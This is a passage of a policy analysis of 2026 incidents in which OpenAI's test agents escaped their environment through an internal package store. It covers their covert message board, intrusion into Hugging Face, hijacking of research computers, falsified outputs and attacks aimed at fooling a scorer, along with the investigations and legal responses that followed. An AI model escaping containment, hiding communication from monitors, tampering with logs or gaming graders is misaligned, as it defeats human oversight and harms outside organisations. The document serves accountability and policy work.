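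A narrow duty would be better. A developer would have to send a short notice within a few days whenever a model left the environment meant to contain it, or entered or altered an outside organisation's systems without permission. The developer could send the details later, after containing the problem, as Arnold and Llerena propose for many incidents. Officials would not first have to decide whether the model was deceptive, or whether anybody would eventually have been hurt. The duty would cover both released and unreleased models.

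The Hugging Face and wiki incidents would clearly have qualified. The RubyGems incident would have qualified only if the researchers are right about what the agents did, so OpenAI would have had to investigate before concluding that it owed no report. The internet access in late May would also have qualified, and that notice would have been the most useful.

This duty would still depend on the developer noticing the event, since a deadline that starts on discovery may never start. According to The Next Web, the monitoring in place did not catch the agents on the wiki. A law on near misses would therefore need minimum standards for monitoring and record-keeping. The code already suggests watching public forums for signs of how people use a model, as Hennis notes, but leaves signatories to choose their methods. Making some monitoring compulsory would reduce the advantage a company gains by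 not looking for incidents, particularly if a regulator could fine it for missing an escape that adequate logs would have shown.

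## The 2026 OpenAI incidents: what the records showed and what was corrected

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The details became public on 26 August 2026, when OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released a 91-page analysis the same day. The investigators reconstructed the break-in mainly from the agents' logs, not from risk assessments written beforehand.

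### What OpenAI's staff had seen

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code known as a flag. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own servers that could go online. From May, agents in training and testing used the store to leave each other notes and to reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI sets out what its staff noticed:

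| Date | What the agents were doing | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Leaving notes in Artifactory and reaching the internet | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know about the notes |
| 27 June | Scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, after an automatic alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
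| 5 July | Controlling Artifactory as administrators, after overloading it | Incident responders, after another alert | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Taking over some of OpenAI's research computers | Responders, after a further alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The staff who investigated it found that agents OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another were using Artifactory as a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. The rebuild happened to wipe it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. They got into Hugging Face's systems three days later.

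OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's records to work out what had happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If Hugging Face had kept poorer logs, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the agents to the intrusion.

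OpenAI described the missed signals in two ways on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its blog post, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" fits the evidence better, because the on-call staff had the essential facts in June.

### What METR and Redwood could check

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

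The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had said that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the work, reports that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to produce the flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

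Hiding the answers better would have done little to prevent this, but removing impossible tasks might have helped a good deal. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI set limits on the investigation. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added by OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The questions covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation or how the behaviour arose in training. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings in May and June and why the test continued. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, but it was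 working for OpenAI's lawyers.

The researchers could not settle everything, even for the days they studied. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, which would help OpenAI argue under EU law that a model it never released caused most of the damage.

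The logs are not fully reliable. In more than 7% of transcripts, METR found outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that agents failed to alter the logs after they were recorded. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to the computers that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board a day later, so METR could not rule out that agents had edited it first.

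Readers on LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. One wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial freedom of American air-accident investigators. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The critics are right that the scope was too narrow. But OpenAI, though not obliged to, invited the researchers back twice and added a nearly complete set of transcripts to the roughly 285 it had first selected.

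Anthropic's review of its own incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide their actions. In October, Anthropic judged a separate case more harshly. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic called that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute replayed the test and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Repeating an event gives investigators a much better chance of finding out what would have prevented it, but METR could not run such an experiment on OpenAI's research model.

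### What the earlier assessments predicted

The break-in happened while OpenAI was assessing its models' risks. OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to learn what a model can do and which safeguards the customers' version will need. A high score suggests that the model would be dangerous if an attacker used it, but does not show how likely the model is to attack another company on its own initiative. OpenAI did not create a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task until after the incident. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

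SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish an assessment of the research model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but an assessment of the product with its usual filters would be a poor guide to the risks of agents that ran without them.

OpenAI had come closer to predicting the problem in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking but concluded that the model was not autonomous enough to need extra safeguards against misalignment. In July, newer agents kept up an attack for days, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring of their written reasoning on the tests. The incident does not prove that the February conclusion was wrong, because the models were different.

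OpenAI had therefore foreseen the agents' hacking ability reasonably well, but it wrongly assumed that the test environment would contain them. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, even though OpenAI had tested the environment.

### The AI Office's questions

On 24 August, two days before OpenAI published its report, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she discussed the requests in October, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

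As Constantin and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describe them, the requests covered three subjects:

- security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and what prevents people or other AI systems from stealing them
- outside evaluation, including how much access evaluators get and what the company does with their recommendations
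- monitoring of how people use a model after its release

The questions on security apply closely to the Hugging Face incident. The questions on monitoring largely don't, because they concern how OpenAI monitors its customers, and its failure was in monitoring its own tests. Full answers to them would not explain why its staff let a test continue in June.

The AI Office does not seem to have explained publicly why it found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A general weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses which documents to hand over. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. It is unclear whether the two companies received the same questions as everyone else or additional ones about their incidents.

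The Commission also sought advice from its scientific panel of independent experts. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

By 6 December the requests had not led to any published finding. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that both companies were likely to face EU investigations, which could open as early as December, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

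### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws much older than SB 53. One prohibits unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The other covers public nuisances, which are acts that endanger or seriously disturb a community. Neither requires 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage, so Bonta can pursue an incident that the state's emergency office said OpenAI did not have to report.

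Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI repeatedly told the public it tested models in secure environments and monitored them robustly, but removed protections during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's August account supports some of them. The company acknowledged that it had run the tests with reduced safeguards and without its reasoning monitors, and that it should have responded earlier. It did not concede that it had misled anyone. It could argue that it removed filters to measure the models' full ability, a legitimate purpose, and that its statements about monitoring referred to other work, such as internal coding. Much would then depend on exactly what OpenAI had promised, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

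Bonta is correct that OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, but he oversimplifies how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. He writes that OpenAI says it became aware of this only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's published account, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, though that alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's computers and came three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems.

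The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Lost control" needs a definition, since it might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a company. Even so, the figure is far higher than the number of incidents OpenAI had described in public. California obtained it through the Attorney General's investigation, not through an incident report.

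Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He alleges it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI may have legal grounds for withholding some material, such as trade secrets or advice from its lawyers, but these would hardly justify refusing to list the incidents at all. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

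Bonta wants the court to impose penalties on OpenAI and order it to remove the danger. The order could matter more than the penalties, because the unfair competition law limits them to $2,500 per violation and the total would depend on how the court counted violations.

### When an assessment becomes evidence against its author

A company's opponents can use its published safety documents against it, whether those documents are reassuring or frank about risks. Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about secure testing misleading, and he cites its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, going back nearly a decade, to argue that it could have foreseen the harm.

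Accounts written after an incident carry a similar risk. California's evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. The rules do not give the same protection to a company's own statement that it should have acted earlier. A lawyer reviewing OpenAI's two August documents would probably have preferred "could" to "should" in both.

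This probably affects what companies write. They are most likely to leave out who knew what and when, which is also what an investigator most needs. OpenAI's allegedly thin answers to the subpoenas fit this explanation, though a company might resist a subpoena for many other reasons. But saying little also carries legal risk. Bonta criticises OpenAI for withholding information, and the AI Office responded to incomplete voluntary documents with formal demands.

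Aviation law offers a partial solution. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages but lets courts see the underlying facts. Lawmakers could treat an AI developer's incident reports to a regulator the same way. The company could then explain its mistakes candidly, and a court could still see the logs, internal messages and earlier promises to the public. The protection should not cover promotional claims about safety, because companies already have enough reason to make them.

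In July METR called on AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported. A company that decides case by case whether to invite investigators can exclude them when the evidence looks worst.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made corrections in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Correction |
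|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed a shared login and blocked known escape routes |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym and sharply restricted the test environment's network connections |
| 23–25 July | Shut down the research model and related models, and stopped training them |
| August | Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release |
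| By 26 August | Required monitoring of models' written reasoning in more training and tests, and set new rules for responding to alerts |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access |
| By November | Introduced safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release |

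The August monitoring rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the more powerful Astra class, it covers all tool use. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring might do less well against behaviour that nobody has seen before.

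More alerts would not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June even though they understood much of what it meant. The more important correction is therefore that OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. This rule would have required staff to pause the test in June if OpenAI had classed a scan of its network as that severe.

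Some of the August measures were still plans. For example, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company and had not finished its criteria for escalating misaligned behaviour. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. METR and Redwood had not examined the corrections because these were outside the agreed scope. The September pause shows that the problem persisted, since a research model reached the internet again less than a month after OpenAI described its new defences.

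*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains OpenAI's later changes. The new reviews apply before staff start using a model, so they address a gap in laws that focus on release. OpenAI also ended live internet access in its frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the July tests would have had to explain why Artifactory could not become a way out of the test environment, but the people writing it might have trusted the same untested assumptions as the people who built the environment.

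No authority is known to have ordered any of these corrections. The law did compel information, in replies to the AI Office and to Bonta's subpoenas. The prospect of enforcement may still have influenced OpenAI's choices, particularly after the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August. But OpenAI had shut down the research model before then and had strong reasons of its own to do so, since the agents had also taken over part of its research infrastructure.

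Some of the voluntary measures could become binding. If OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule into its published framework, California could penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for ignoring it. If OpenAI only promised the rule in a blog post, it could drop the rule without publishing a justification, although a misleading claim that the rule still applied might break the law.

In August, OpenAI also asked California to widen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. The proposal came near the end of the legislative session, so any bill would probably have to wait for the next session, which begins on 7 December. The requirement would change little for OpenAI, which has already adopted much of this monitoring, and would impose the cost on its competitors as well. Lawmakers should still take the idea seriously, and they should add a duty to act on what the monitoring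 finds, because OpenAI's staff had enough information to stop the test in June.
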